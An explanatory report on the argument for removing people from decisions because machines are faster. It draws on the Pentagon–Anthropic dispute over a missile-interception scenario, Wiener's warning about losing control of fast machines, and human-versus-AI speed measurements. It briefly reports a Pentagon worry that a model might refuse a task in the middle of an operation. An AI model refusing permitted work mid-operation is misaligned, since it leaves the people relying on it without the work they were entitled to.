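# Human reaction speed, machine speed and the argument for removing people from decisions

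## The argument and its premises

Machines can make some decisions in less time than a person needs to notice that a decision is due. An airbag fires before the driver knows there has been a crash, and people accept that the driver has no say. Engineers, officers and officials conclude from cases like this that people should be removed from any decision where a machine is much faster and delay is harmful. They apply this reasoning to shooting down missiles, defending computer networks and trading shares, and some would extend it to government. This report calls the reasoning the speed argument.

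### The missile exchange

A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, produced the argument in close to its simplest form. In August 2025 Emil Michael, the US under secretary of war for research and engineering, took over the Pentagon's AI portfolio and began renegotiating contracts with the companies that supply its models, including Anthropic. (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.) Anthropic, whose chief executive is Dario Amodei, would not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no person involved. Michael wanted permission for all lawful uses, and he put hypothetical cases to the company to show why.

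Michael later described one of them on a podcast, All-In's *Inside the Iran War and the Pentagon's Feud with Anthropic* (2026). A Chinese hypersonic missile comes up, and the defenders have 90 seconds to hit it from space before it separates and they can no longer tell the payload from the decoys. The shot would be part of Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile shield. Michael said a person lacks the reaction time and may be unable to pick out the target by eye. He thought the risk of letting a machine do it was "pretty low", since the shot happens in space, against something that is trying to hit you.

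Accounts of Amodei's answer differ. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, first reported the exchange and placed it in early December 2025. People familiar with the administration told him that Amodei wanted the Pentagon to check with Anthropic during the attack. People familiar with Anthropic's view told him that the company had offered an exception for missile defence. A company spokesman called the first account "patently false" and said that every version of its proposed contract language allowed missile defence. NBC News' *Anthropic offered Pentagon the ability to use AI systems for missile defense* also reports that the company agreed to such use, citing an unnamed person familiar with the matter. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* describes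 the weapon as an intercontinental ballistic missile and places the meeting in January. In that article, a defence official says Amodei replied, roughly, that the Pentagon could call and they would work it out.

Michael's own accounts don't quite match each other either. In two interviews published on 6 March 2026, he said that Anthropic had been willing to make an exception for the missile, and then quoted the remark about telephoning. On All-In, the instruction was to call if he needed "another exception". In Pirate Wires (2026), it was to call "every time something happens". The first could be an offer to amend a contract outside an emergency, though Michael took it to cover a crisis as well. The second would mean calling a company executive after radar detects a missile and before an interceptor is launched. Michael says that 20 people in the room could confirm his account.

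The two sides were not far apart on missile defence. Albergotti reports that in February Amodei repeated to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that Claude could automate it. Michael objected to relying on exceptions because he could not predict every use the military would find for AI over the next 20 years. He also feared that a model might refuse a task, or that the company might switch it off, in the middle of an operation. In the lawsuit that followed, Anthropic responded in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) that its usage policy gives it no means of intervening in military decisions. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) based his refusal on concerns about the reliability and oversight of today's systems, but granted that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense".

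The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which bars its products from defence work. A federal appeals court upheld the label two to one on 25 September 2026, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). A judge in California had found a parallel action by the Pentagon illegal that summer.

### Terms for time and control

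The dispute conflated the decision about whether to fire, which had to be made in 90 seconds, with the decision about whether the contract permits a machine to fire, which took up three months of talks. A few terms help distinguish such decisions.

- *Latency* is the time from the moment events call for a decision to the moment it takes effect. If a smoke alarm sounds at 3:00 and the sprinklers open at 3:02, the latency is two minutes.
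- *Throughput* is the number of decisions that a person, an office or a machine can make in a given time, whatever the latency of each. A passport office can issue two thousand passports a day while every applicant waits six weeks.
- A *deadline* is the moment after which a decision no longer changes the outcome, or changes it much less. For a driver, it is the last point at which braking still stops the car short of the wall.
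- The *critical path* is the chain of steps that sets how long a whole process takes, so that shortening any other step saves nothing. Dinner comes no sooner for faster potato-peeling if everyone is waiting on the roast.

Three more terms describe how much control a person has over the machine. With a human *in the loop*, nothing happens until a person approves it, as when a bank holds a large transfer for a clerk's signature. With a human *on the loop*, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it, as when a driver keeps a hand near the wheel of a car that steers itself. With the human *out of the loop*, the machine acts and no one can step in before the action takes effect, as when an airbag inflates.

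A machine's speed can move a person from one of these positions to another even if their formal role stays the same. A supervisor with a stop button is on the loop if the machine takes a minute to act, but out of the loop if it takes a twentieth of a second, because a person cannot react that quickly.

The last term, *AI agent*, means an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using software tools, with little or no human input between steps. An agent asked to fix a bug in a program may read the code, change it, run the tests and install the fix before anyone looks at it. *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* describes Claude working this way in some configurations, planning and adapting as it carries out open-ended tasks, and states that this use carries more risk than answering questions. Agents matter to the speed argument because they bring machine latency to work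 that used to be a long series of human decisions.

### The five premises

Spelled out, the argument in the missile case has five premises.

1. The machine completes the deciding step much faster than a person does.
2. A late decision is worth little.
3. The person is what makes the decision late.
4. The machine's errors cost less than the delay.
5. No other arrangement meets the deadline and leaves the decision with people.

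The conclusion is that the person should be removed from that decision. Michael comes close to stating all five premises. In his account, the person lacks the reaction time, the target disappears among decoys after 90 seconds, and a bad shot in space does little harm. He also told All-In that automated interception in general is "the only way" to deal with such a threat, which is the fifth premise.

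People who use the argument tend to prove the first premise and treat the third as proved along with it. Some arithmetic shows why that doesn't work. Let *S* be the time that sensors need to find and track the missile, *E* the time that the interceptor needs to reach it, and *D* the deadline. Let *P* be the time a person takes to decide and *M* the time a machine takes. Removing the person rescues the decision only if both of these hold:

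*S* + *P* + *E* > *D*  and  *S* + *M* + *E* ≤ *D*

In an invented example, *D* is 90 seconds, the sensors need 30 seconds, a person needs 20 to decide, and a machine needs a tenth of a second. If the interceptor takes 50 seconds to arrive, 10 seconds remain for deciding, so the person misses the deadline and the machine meets it. If the interceptor takes 70 seconds, even an instant decision would be too late, so removing the person gains nothing. If it takes 20 seconds, 40 remain, which is enough time for the person. The machine decides 200 times faster than the person in all three cases, but the person's decision time causes a failure only in the first.

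The second premise depends on how the value of a decision changes with time. Michael's case has a clear deadline, because the missile separates at a particular moment and the problem is different afterwards. Many decisions have no such deadline. They get gradually worse with delay, or better if the delay brings information, so the claim that one of them would come too late needs a separate argument.

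Michael was more careful about the fourth premise than the scenario alone suggests. He told All-In that a laser that misses a drone has simply missed, that he would accept less risk over a densely populated area, and that no system posing a real risk to civilians was ready to launch. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports that the military is writing procedures for different degrees of autonomy according to the risk. Michael also mixed in a separate claim about accuracy. A person who can't tell a warhead from a decoy by eye would fail even with an hour to decide, so this claim supports using a machine even when there is no hurry. But accuracy also counts against a machine that picks the wrong object, however fast it is. Amodei and Michael both held that AI was not yet ready for autonomous weapons that put civilians at risk, but they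 disagreed about whether the company should set the limits through its contract or the Pentagon should set them within the law.

The fifth premise gets the least attention. An arrangement can meet the deadline without a person making a decision in that time. For instance, people might settle beforehand the conditions under which the machine fires. Anthropic's missile exception was a small example of settling something early. A clause agreed months before an interception does not slow it down.

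All five premises must be true of the same decision, and the conclusion applies only to that decision. An attack on the United States would require at least two decisions: whether to shoot down the incoming missile and whether to fire nuclear weapons back. Both would have to be made quickly, but the defence department wants a machine to handle only the interception. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's story, a senior defence official said that a human stays in the loop on every decision to use nuclear weapons, and that no policy to change this was under consideration.

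### Two extensions

Two further arguments carry the conclusion beyond cases like the interceptor.

The first is that rivals will automate, so we must too. Michael told All-In that China already has drone swarms, and that he had warned Anthropic's people that China was stealing the company's models, would remove the safeguards and use the models against the United States. He asked, in effect, why the American version should be the less capable one. In CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Amodei also said he was concerned that "we may need to keep up" on fully autonomous weapons. He did not oppose them categorically, but said that the contest could not become a total race to the bottom.

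Competition changes the argument because the deadline then depends partly on how quickly the other side acts, whereas in the missile case it is fixed by physics and the missile's design. Each side that automates leaves its rival less time to respond. A government might then accept machine errors it would otherwise refuse, for fear of losing to a rival that accepted them first. This reasoning depends on whether the rival will in fact automate and whether being faster is enough to win.

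The second extension applies the argument to government. On this view, as machines take over more trading, computer attack and defence, and ordinary business, events will arrive faster than legislatures and courts can deal with them, so people should hand government over to machines too. Neither Michael nor Amodei said this. The nearest thing in their dispute is an exchange in the same CBS News interview. Amodei said that Congress ought to set the rules for military AI but "is not the fastest moving body in the world", and that in the meantime Anthropic had to draw a line. The interviewer, Jo Ling Kent, said that if the technology kept up its pace, Congress would never catch up. Amodei replied that there is "only catching up once", because the pace is fast but the issues it raises are few.

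His answer distinguishes the speed of a technology from the number of decisions it requires of a legislature, which the second extension treats as the same thing. If AI raises a handful of large questions, a delay of a year or two may be tolerable. If it raises new ones every week, Congress will also have trouble handling the number of them. In either case, the extension needs the five premises to hold for budgets, statutes and court judgments, where no event like a missile's separation sets the deadline.

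### Wiener's warning

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), made the observation behind the speed argument in a lecture in December 1959. He published it in *Science* as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). Over a limited range, he observed, machines act far faster than people. People may therefore not understand how a machine did a task until long after it is over, when their criticism is useless. He wrote that people may lose effective control of their machines "by the very slowness of our human actions". His example was a driver whose car has hit the wall before he can react to what he sees.

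Wiener argued that the power to stop a machine doesn't help if the operator's information comes too late. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, who has sound muscles but can't stand because he receives no information about the position of his limbs. The sorcerer's apprentice, who has set a broom to carry water, is in a similar position because he might drown while looking up the spell that stops it. The problem can also occur when the process is slow. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold stock before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

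Wiener therefore argued that if a machine's action is too fast and irrevocable for people to interfere, whoever starts it had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. He also wanted human understanding of machines to develop in step with their performance, and he called it naive to assume that rushing ahead with new powers is always better. He accepted the first premise, which others now use to justify haste, but saw it as a reason for caution.

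Both inferences start from a true observation but diverge at the fourth premise. The speed argument weighs the machine's errors against the harm from delay as if the two were independent. Wiener argued that they are linked, because the gap in speed that makes the person late also leaves nobody to catch the machine's errors. The faster the machine, the more damage an error does, unless something else limits it. In Michael's scenario, the damage is limited because the aim is simple and a wrong shot goes off in space. Wiener's own military example was a learning machine that decides when to push the button in a nuclear war, which he thought somebody was quite likely to build. It would have to train on war games, because a real war long enough to teach it would probably wipe out humanity first. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points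 at the expense of national survival.

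## How much faster machines are than people

The first premise of the speed argument is that a machine decides much faster than a person. This is clearly true of airbags. For AI in general, published comparisons range from ten million times faster than people to no faster in any meaningful sense. Most of the disagreement comes from comparing different things. A processor's smallest step takes about a billionth of a second but is not a decision, while an AI agent may need an hour to complete a whole task.

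### How long people take

The quickest human responses involve almost no decision. Researchers measure them as simple reaction time, the time a person takes to make a known response to a known signal, such as pressing a button when a light comes on. In *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015) tested 1,469 adults in New Zealand, who clicked a mouse each time a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. They took 231 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) on average, or 213 after subtracting the delay from the monitor and mouse. Using a separate finger-tapping test, the researchers estimated that people needed about 131 milliseconds just to detect the bull's-eye. Reaction time rose by only about half a millisecond per year of age. Slow computers can add up to 100 milliseconds to such measurements, which may be why some researchers concluded that people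 have slowed down since Victorian times.

People take longer to respond when they have to recognise what the signal is. BioNumbers' *Reaction time*, an entry in a Harvard database of biological measurements, gives averages of 220 milliseconds for simple reactions and 384 for recognition.

Choosing among several responses adds more time, and psychologists have a formula for it. Hick's law, named after the psychologist who proposed it in 1952, relates the reaction time *T* to the person's uncertainty *H* about which signal will come:

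*T* = *a* + *b* × *H*

The constants *a* and *b* come from experiment. *H* is in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. With *n* equally likely signals, *H* = log₂ *n*, so doubling the number of signals adds one bit. Hick sat in front of ten lamps with a finger on each of ten Morse keys, and pressed the key that matched whichever lamp lit up. His results give a *b* of about 200 milliseconds per bit. Suppose that *a* is also 200. Two lamps then take 400 milliseconds, four take 600 and eight take 800. (Hick used *n* + 1 instead of *n*, because the person also doesn't know whether any lamp is about to light.)

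If some signals are more likely than others, *H* is the sum of *p* × log₂(1/*p*) over all the signals, where *p* is the probability of each. If one of two lamps lights nine times out of ten, *H* drops from 1 bit to 0.47, and the average response time drops from 400 milliseconds to about 294 because people react faster to signals they expect.

*How Relevant is Hick's Law for HCI?* (Liu, Gori and colleagues, 2020), a review for designers of computer interfaces, concludes that the law holds only for simple tasks between about 1 and 4 bits, and that practice can almost abolish the effect. In one study it describes, two months of training cut *b* from 73 milliseconds per bit to 23. In another, after more than 75,000 trials, responses to 1,023 possible signals were about as quick as responses to 31. The number of options also hardly matters when the response comes naturally, as in reading a digit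 aloud. So a well-drilled operator can choose among familiar responses in well under a second. But Hick's law doesn't predict how long an officer needs to work out whether a radar track is a missile or an airliner.

Even a familiar response such as braking takes longer when the car has been steering itself, because the driver must first look up, work out what is happening and get hands and feet into place. In simulator studies, drivers typically take over in two or three seconds, but some need more than ten. At 30 metres per second, an ordinary motorway speed, the car covers about 6 metres during a simple reaction and 75 metres during a take-over of two and a half seconds.

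Decisions that rest on written information take minutes. Adults silently read English at around 240 words a minute, so a 500-word briefing takes about two minutes. Groups are slower still because their members take turns speaking. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) gives 160 words a minute as the recommended pace for a spoken presentation. If ten committee members each speak at that pace for three minutes, they take half an hour before anyone replies.

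### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister, biologists at the California Institute of Technology, estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second, more or less regardless of what the person is doing. To get this figure, they count the different actions a person could have taken that would have mattered to the task, convert that number to bits and divide by the time taken.

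The first example is a typist who copies 120 words a minute, or ten keystrokes a second at five characters a word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, rather than the five or six it would carry if the dozens of keys were equally likely. Typists rely on this predictability and slow down sharply when typing random characters. At about one bit per keystroke, the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second.

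Slow fingers could explain that result, but some contests separate taking information in from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so identifying the right one takes 65 bits. One record-holder studied it for about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. Memorising a shuffled pack of cards gives a similar rate. The pack has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, and the 2018 record-holder memorised one in 12.74 seconds, or nearly 18 bits per second.

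Ten bits per second is a round figure for rates that vary fairly widely. Zheng and Meister's table lists about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits, 28 to 45 for reading, and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. They estimate that the senses take in about a billion bits per second, far more than any of these rates.

Jiang (2026) points out in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that the figure of 10 bits per second counts only choices that change the outcome of the task. A cube solver's choice of which face to turn counts, but the fine control of the fingers doesn't. Jiang also allows that thought might run faster than behaviour reveals. Neither point matters much for the speed argument, because a decision takes effect only through behaviour. It matters more here that the figure is a throughput rather than a reaction time. A person who can keep up that rate for an hour still needs about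 a fifth of a second to react to anything.

### What machines do in that time

A processor's clock is a repeating electrical pulse that synchronizes its circuits. At one gigahertz (GHz) it ticks a billion times a second, so each cycle lasts one nanosecond. A circuit might add two numbers in that time.

A control loop, in which a machine repeatedly reads a sensor, computes a correction and applies it, comes closer to a decision. Gwern's *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* gives the example of a virtual-reality headset, which redraws the scene every 10 milliseconds in response to the wearer's movements. That is about 21 redraws in the 213 milliseconds a person needs to click a mouse.

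If the computer is somewhere else, the network adds a delay that a faster processor can't remove. Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second. London and New York are roughly 5,600 kilometres apart, so a request and its reply spend at least 56 milliseconds in transit, and real cables and routers add to this.

Language models, the kind of AI behind Claude and most agents, are slower than any of these. They produce text in tokens, which are often short words or pieces of longer ones. In English, a token averages about three-quarters of a word. The model usually produces each token in one pass, a long series of calculations on the text so far, and it can't start the next token until it has finished the current one. Tokens per second for a single user therefore shows how long that user has to wait. The total for all users is throughput, which an operator can raise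 by buying more computers without shortening anyone's wait.

### Ten million times faster, or ten thousand

The most dramatic comparison is between the speeds of processors and neurons. A 1 GHz processor runs through a billion cycles a second, while a fast neuron fires about 100 times a second, a ratio of ten million to one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligent AI could be catastrophic, used these speeds in a 2010 debate as a reason to expect computers to beat brains, according to a comment on Erdil's *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024).

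Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have since made a more cautious estimate in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the website for their book about AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They suppose that it takes 1,000 sequential transistor operations to do the work of one neural spike. Dividing the ten million by 1,000 leaves machines thinking 10,000 times faster than people. They consider this allowance generous. It covers only the information in the spike, not the calculation that determines whether a neuron fires, but they would be surprised if that calculation took much more than a thousand sequential steps.

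Yudkowsky and Soares present this as a point about what physics permits, and it is reasonable for that purpose. It has little bearing on premise 1, because nobody has a program that does human-style thinking at one short chain of transistor operations per spike, and someone deciding today whether to take a person out of a decision has to judge by the machines that exist.

### Erdil's objection

Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, examined what takes up time in those machines, working step by step from the clock cycle to the token.

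1. The A100, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia, runs at up to 1.41 GHz, so a cycle takes about 0.7 nanoseconds. Reaching the nearest of the chip's memory caches takes about 30 cycles, and the next nearest takes 200 to 350.
2. Language models consist largely of matrix multiplications, in which the chip multiplies large grids of numbers. Memory delays and set-up time mean that the A100 needs at least 4.5 microseconds (millionths of a second) for even the smallest of these.
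3. A multiplication big enough to make good use of the chip takes about 100 microseconds.
4. A large model might have 100 layers, each with at least two multiplications that must happen in sequence, which makes 200.
5. Two hundred multiplications at 100 microseconds each take 20 milliseconds. The model can therefore produce about 50 tokens per second for any one user.

The clock ticks about 28 million times in the 20 milliseconds it takes to produce one token. Nearly all of the ten-million-fold speed advantage is lost to fetching numbers from memory and waiting for the previous layer to finish.

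The same chip can serve many users in the same 20 milliseconds, and Erdil thinks this is machines' main advantage. He recommends comparing people and AI by total computation instead of speed. By that measure, he argues, there was "no meaningful sense" in which the models of 2024 thought faster than people. A common estimate puts the brain's computing power at about 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly equal to that of the H100, Nvidia's successor to the A100. That would be enough to run a leading model of the time at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second.

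This last part of the argument is weaker than the five steps. One commenter objected that a chip's rating describes the output it delivers to a user, while the figure for the brain is a guess about its internal activity. No brain can actually produce 1,000 tokens a second. Even 50 tokens per second was already fast. The same commenter worked out that it comes to about 18,000 lines of code an hour, easily a hundred times what a programmer usually writes. Erdil replied that quality has to count. If only output speed mattered, a pocket calculator would think faster than GPT-4. He considered GPT-4 a faster thinker than its predecessor GPT-3.5 on any problem of substance, even though it took longer per token.

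### How much faster the hardware could go

Other commenters accepted Erdil's account of existing chips but denied that it showed a limit. One proposed giving every connection in the network its own multiplying circuit, so that no calculation has to wait for a free circuit. The commenter estimated that a model with 175 billion connections would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as an H100 but could run a million times faster than a brain.

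Erdil answered that a machine with enough circuits to match a brain would cover about two square kilometres. Light would take so long to cross it that a single clock could tick only about 300,000 times a second, and the later layers would still have to wait for the earlier ones. The commenter suggested spreading the circuits over 10,000 chips with optical links and separate clocks. Erdil pointed out that sending signals between chips would still lengthen the time per token. They didn't settle the matter, but the commenter conceded that nobody would build such a machine for ordinary business, because slower, shared hardware earns more for the same silicon and power.

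Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, also considers how much faster AI software could get. He starts with a task that a 70-billion-parameter model finished in 1.5 seconds, at 1,500 tokens per second. (Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts.) He lists ten ways to cut that time. For example, a programming language designed for AI would need fewer tokens for the same program. The model could do less reasoning in words, or run several short attempts in parallel and keep the best. Engineers could strip down the model, cool the chip to run it at a higher clock speed, or build the parameters permanently into the circuits. He wouldn't be surprised if all the improvements together cut the time to 10 milliseconds.

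That is a guess, and Gwern himself doubts that anyone will need complicated programs that quickly. His better argument is that in contests, a fast machine can beat a clever opponent without being clever. A robot hand with a high-speed camera can win every round of rock-paper-scissors by detecting which shape the person is starting to make and picking the one that beats it. Premise 1 is true by a wide margin for a machine like that.

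### Speeds since 2024

Optimistic predictions about hardware have held up well so far. *Cerebras Inference* (Willison, 2024) reports that in August 2024, a few months after Erdil's essay, the chipmaker Cerebras was offering 450 tokens per second on a 70-billion-parameter model and 1,800 on an 8-billion-parameter one. By May 2026, according to measurements by the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in VentureBeat (2026), Cerebras was running Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at 981 tokens per second, about 20 times Erdil's figure.

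Cerebras reached this speed by reducing the delays in Erdil's list. Its chip is the size of a dinner plate and holds a large memory next to the circuits that do the arithmetic, so data reaches them faster. The company also uses speculative decoding, in which a quick method predicts several tokens ahead and the full model checks them together, so one pass can yield more than one token. Kimi K2.6 uses only 32 billion of its trillion parameters for any given token, so it does less computation than its total size suggests.

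Most users of the same model got much slower service. Cerebras was 23 times faster than the median provider, which puts the median at about 43 tokens per second, slightly below the speed Erdil calculated two years earlier. His calculation still describes ordinary service fairly well, but it was wrong as an upper limit.

The Canadian company Taalas has built a model into the chip itself, one of the routes on Gwern's list. Taalas reports a speed of 17,000 tokens per second for each user, and Willison (2026), in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, writes that the demonstration was so fast that a video of it would have looked more like a screenshot. At that rate a token takes 59 microseconds, less than Erdil allowed for one of his 200 multiplications. But the model is small, with 8 billion parameters, and dates from July 2024. To fit it on the chip, Taalas stored its parameters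 at very low precision. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*, by a contractor who worked on the project, acknowledges that this clearly harms the quality of the answers. Erdil's trade-off between speed and quality still exists, although it has shifted a long way in two years.

The trade-off matters for decisions because current models often reason in writing before they answer. If a model needs 2,000 tokens of reasoning to judge whether an object is a threat, it will take 40 seconds at 50 tokens per second, almost half of the 90 seconds in Emil Michael's missile scenario. It will take two seconds at 981 tokens per second and about an eighth of a second at 17,000, though the model that runs at 17,000 might well get the answer wrong. A simple program that checks a radar track against fixed criteria needs no written reasoning and can work at the speed of a control loop, so the claim that machines are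 faster than people can refer to very different speeds.

### From arithmetic to whole tasks

At three-quarters of a word per token, 981 tokens per second is about 736 words per second. A person reads four words per second, so the model writes about 184 times as fast as a person reads. For the median provider, the ratio is only about 8. A commenter on Erdil's essay used a lower rate of 20 words to 50 tokens, which would reduce the 184 to 98. Fifty tokens per second is more than nine times human reading speed, though Erdil described it as not too far from that speed.

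Reading speed shows whether a person could keep up with the machine's output. Typing speed is a better measure for comparing the machine with a person doing the same job, and a fast typist writes two words per second. The table compares speeds at several kinds of work.

| Task | Person | Machine | Machine's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying two 32-bit numbers (up to ten digits each) | Minutes on paper | About a nanosecond | Ten billion times or more |
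| Writing text: small model built into a chip | 2 words/s | 12,750 words/s | About 6,400 times |
| Writing text: Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras | 2 words/s | 736 words/s | About 370 times |
| Writing text: Kimi K2.6, median provider | 2 words/s | 32 words/s | About 16 times |
| Coding job (invented example) | 8 hours | 34 minutes | About 14 times |
| Developing a better engine (invented example) | 100 years | 20 months | About 60 times |

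Using a typist for comparison slightly overstates human speed, since copying is quicker than composing. But the drop in machines' speed advantage, from ten billion times to a few hundred or fewer, is far too large for such details to explain. Circuits do arithmetic directly, while a language model needs an enormous amount of arithmetic for every word, and a whole task also involves steps that aren't arithmetic.

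The coding job builds on a measurement reported by VentureBeat. Artificial Analysis sent Kimi K2.6 a typical coding-agent request, with 10,000 tokens of input and 500 to write. Cerebras returned the complete response in 5.6 seconds. Writing 500 tokens at 981 per second takes only half a second, so the other five seconds or so went to processing the input and reasoning about it. The same request took 163.7 seconds on Moonshot's own service, longer than Michael's entire missile engagement.

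An agent makes many such requests during a job. Suppose it makes 40 and also runs the program's tests ten times, at three minutes each. The requests take just under 4 minutes on Cerebras and 109 minutes on Moonshot's service, and the tests take 30 minutes either way, for totals of 34 and 139 minutes. The model that responds 29 times faster therefore finishes the job only four times faster. If a programmer would need eight hours, the agent is about 14 times faster than the programmer with the quick model and three and a half times faster with the slow one. Even with an infinitely fast model, the tests would still take half an hour, so the agent could be at most 16 times faster than the programmer. This is an example of what computer scientists call Amdahl's law, which says that the part of a job you don't speed up limits how much you gain from speeding up the rest.

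A commenter on Erdil's essay applied Amdahl's law to physical work, using engine design as an example. In the example, an AI does ten years' worth of design in a day and produces 1,000 candidate engines. Factories need a month to make them all in parallel and another month to test them under heavy loads. Ten rounds take about 20 months, compared with 100 years for human designers. The design work is more than 3,000 times faster, but the whole project is only about 60 times faster.

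Another participant thought this underrated a very fast mind. Such a mind, they said, could write much better simulations, test most designs without building them, and choose projects that avoid slow steps ("You don't need to wait for paint to dry if you don't use paint"). The first commenter replied that simulations are only as good as the experimental data behind them, and that mammalian cells take hours to weeks to grow complex structures, no matter how fast anyone thinks. How far simulation can replace experiment probably varies a lot by field. A software test may take minutes, while a drug trial has to last long enough for the drug's effects to appear in patients.

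## When a late decision is worse than a machine's decision

The second premise of the speed argument is that a late decision is worth little. Its value depends on the *default outcome*, which is what happens if nobody decides before the deadline. If a driver doesn't brake for a stopped lorry, the default outcome is a crash, whereas if a council official doesn't rule on a garden shed this week, the applicant waits another week.

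### The expected loss from waiting

A rough comparison between a person and a machine needs five quantities:

- *F* is the chance that the person decides before the deadline.
- *D* is the loss from the default outcome. (In the missile arithmetic, *D* stood for the deadline itself.)
- *L* is the loss from a wrong decision.
- *h* is the person's error rate when they do decide in time.
- *m* is the machine's error rate.

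Assume that the machine always meets the deadline and that a correct decision costs nothing. A person who misses the deadline incurs the default loss, and a person who meets it sometimes decides wrongly. On average, the losses are:

Person: (1 − *F*)*D* + *FhL*

Machine: *mL*

Handing the decision over therefore lowers the expected loss when *mL* < (1 − *F*)*D* + *FhL*.

The following figures for the driver and the lorry are invented. The driver has a 60% chance of reacting in time and, when he does, makes the wrong decision 2% of the time. The machine always reacts in time but makes the wrong decision 5% of the time. A crash counts as a loss of 100, and so does a wrong decision, such as swerving into oncoming traffic. The driver's expected loss is 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 0.02 × 100 = 41.2, and the machine's is 0.05 × 100 = 5. The machine's error rate is two and a half times the driver's, but its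 expected loss is much lower because late reactions account for 40 of the driver's 41.2.

The next example has the same speeds and error rates but different stakes. A city wants to decide by this evening whether to demolish a cracked building. If nobody decides, the building stays fenced off for another day, which counts as a loss of 1. A wrong decision, such as demolishing a sound building, counts as a loss of 1,000. A human inspector's expected loss is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.02 × 1,000 = 12.4, and the machine's is 50. The inspector should keep the decision, although she misses the deadline as often as the driver does.

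With these speeds and error rates, the machine should take over only if the default outcome does more than about a tenth as much harm as a wrong decision. The exact threshold is *D*/*L* = (*m* − *Fh*)/(1 − *F*), or 0.095. Showing that a machine is a thousand times faster does not establish how large *D*/*L* is.

Letting the evening pass is another option in the demolition example, which the formula leaves out. It results in a loss of 1, less than with either the inspector or the machine, and the inspector can use the extra day to take measurements and reduce her error rate. When the default outcome is this mild, waiting is an alternative to both a fast machine and a slow person.

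A sufficiently accurate machine can be the better choice even when a decision isn't urgent. If the machine's error rate fell to 1%, its expected loss on the building would be 10, less than the inspector's 12.4. But as with Michael's decoys, the reason to use the machine would be mostly its accuracy, not its speed.

### Research on urgent decisions

Engineers have made this kind of comparison for decades. A chapter by Raja Parasuraman and Evan Byrne, excerpted by Taylor & Francis, describes an expected-value analysis that Parasuraman and Thomas Sheridan published in 2000. It compared people and automation on accuracy alone. A related 1999 analysis by Toshiyuki Inagaki, an engineer at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, also included the time window in which a correction still works after something goes wrong. He found that automation should have control when the person can't respond effectively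 within that window.

His example was an engine failure during take-off. Before each take-off, pilots work out a speed called V1. Below it they can still stop on the runway, and above it they should continue, because an airliner can climb with one engine out. If an engine fails just before V1, the pilot has perhaps a second or two to choose. If the pilot does nothing, the plane keeps accelerating and takes off, which is usually survivable. Braking too late may send it off the end of the runway. Here a late decision is worse than no decision, but the formula treats the two as equal.

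Inagaki concluded that authority over this choice should pass between the pilot and the machine according to the situation, rather than always resting with one of them. In *Adaptive Automation* (2003), he describes more familiar ways of dividing the work, such as giving each task to whichever is more capable, or automating everything a machine can do. The speed argument resembles the first, with speed as the measure of capability.

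A better display can also help while leaving the decision with the person. *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation* (Inagaki, Takae and Moray, 1999) tested an interface that showed "Go" or "Abort" when an engine failed but left the pilot the authority to decide. It worked better than a conventional interface. Such a display raises *F* in the formula, but with the driver's figures, *F* would have to reach about 97% to match the machine, so a small improvement wouldn't be enough.

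*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, divides a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and proposes that designers could automate each stage to a different degree. On its ten-level scale, a computer at level 5 acts if a person approves, at level 6 gives the person a limited time to veto the action, and at level 7 acts and then informs the person. The paper accepts a high level of automation for choosing the action when people have no time to respond. But a machine can often do the slow analysis and leave the choice to a person.

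Error rates also depend on how long the person takes. Suppose the driver reacts to the lorry on instinct, which raises the chance of acting in time from 60% to 95% but also raises the error rate from 2% to 10%. The expected loss falls from 41.2 to 14.5, so reacting on instinct is much better than deciding carefully, though still worse than the machine's decision. In the demolition example, the same haste would raise the inspector's expected loss from 12.4 to about 95.

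In *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty*, Horvitz and Rutledge represented the value of an action as changing over time, so that a program could weigh further calculation against the value lost by acting later. A doctor faces a similar choice with a patient who is getting worse. Another test may improve the diagnosis but leave less time for the treatment to work. Neither the doctor nor the program has a single deadline, so both must first estimate how quickly the outcome gets worse with delay.

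### Costs outside the formula

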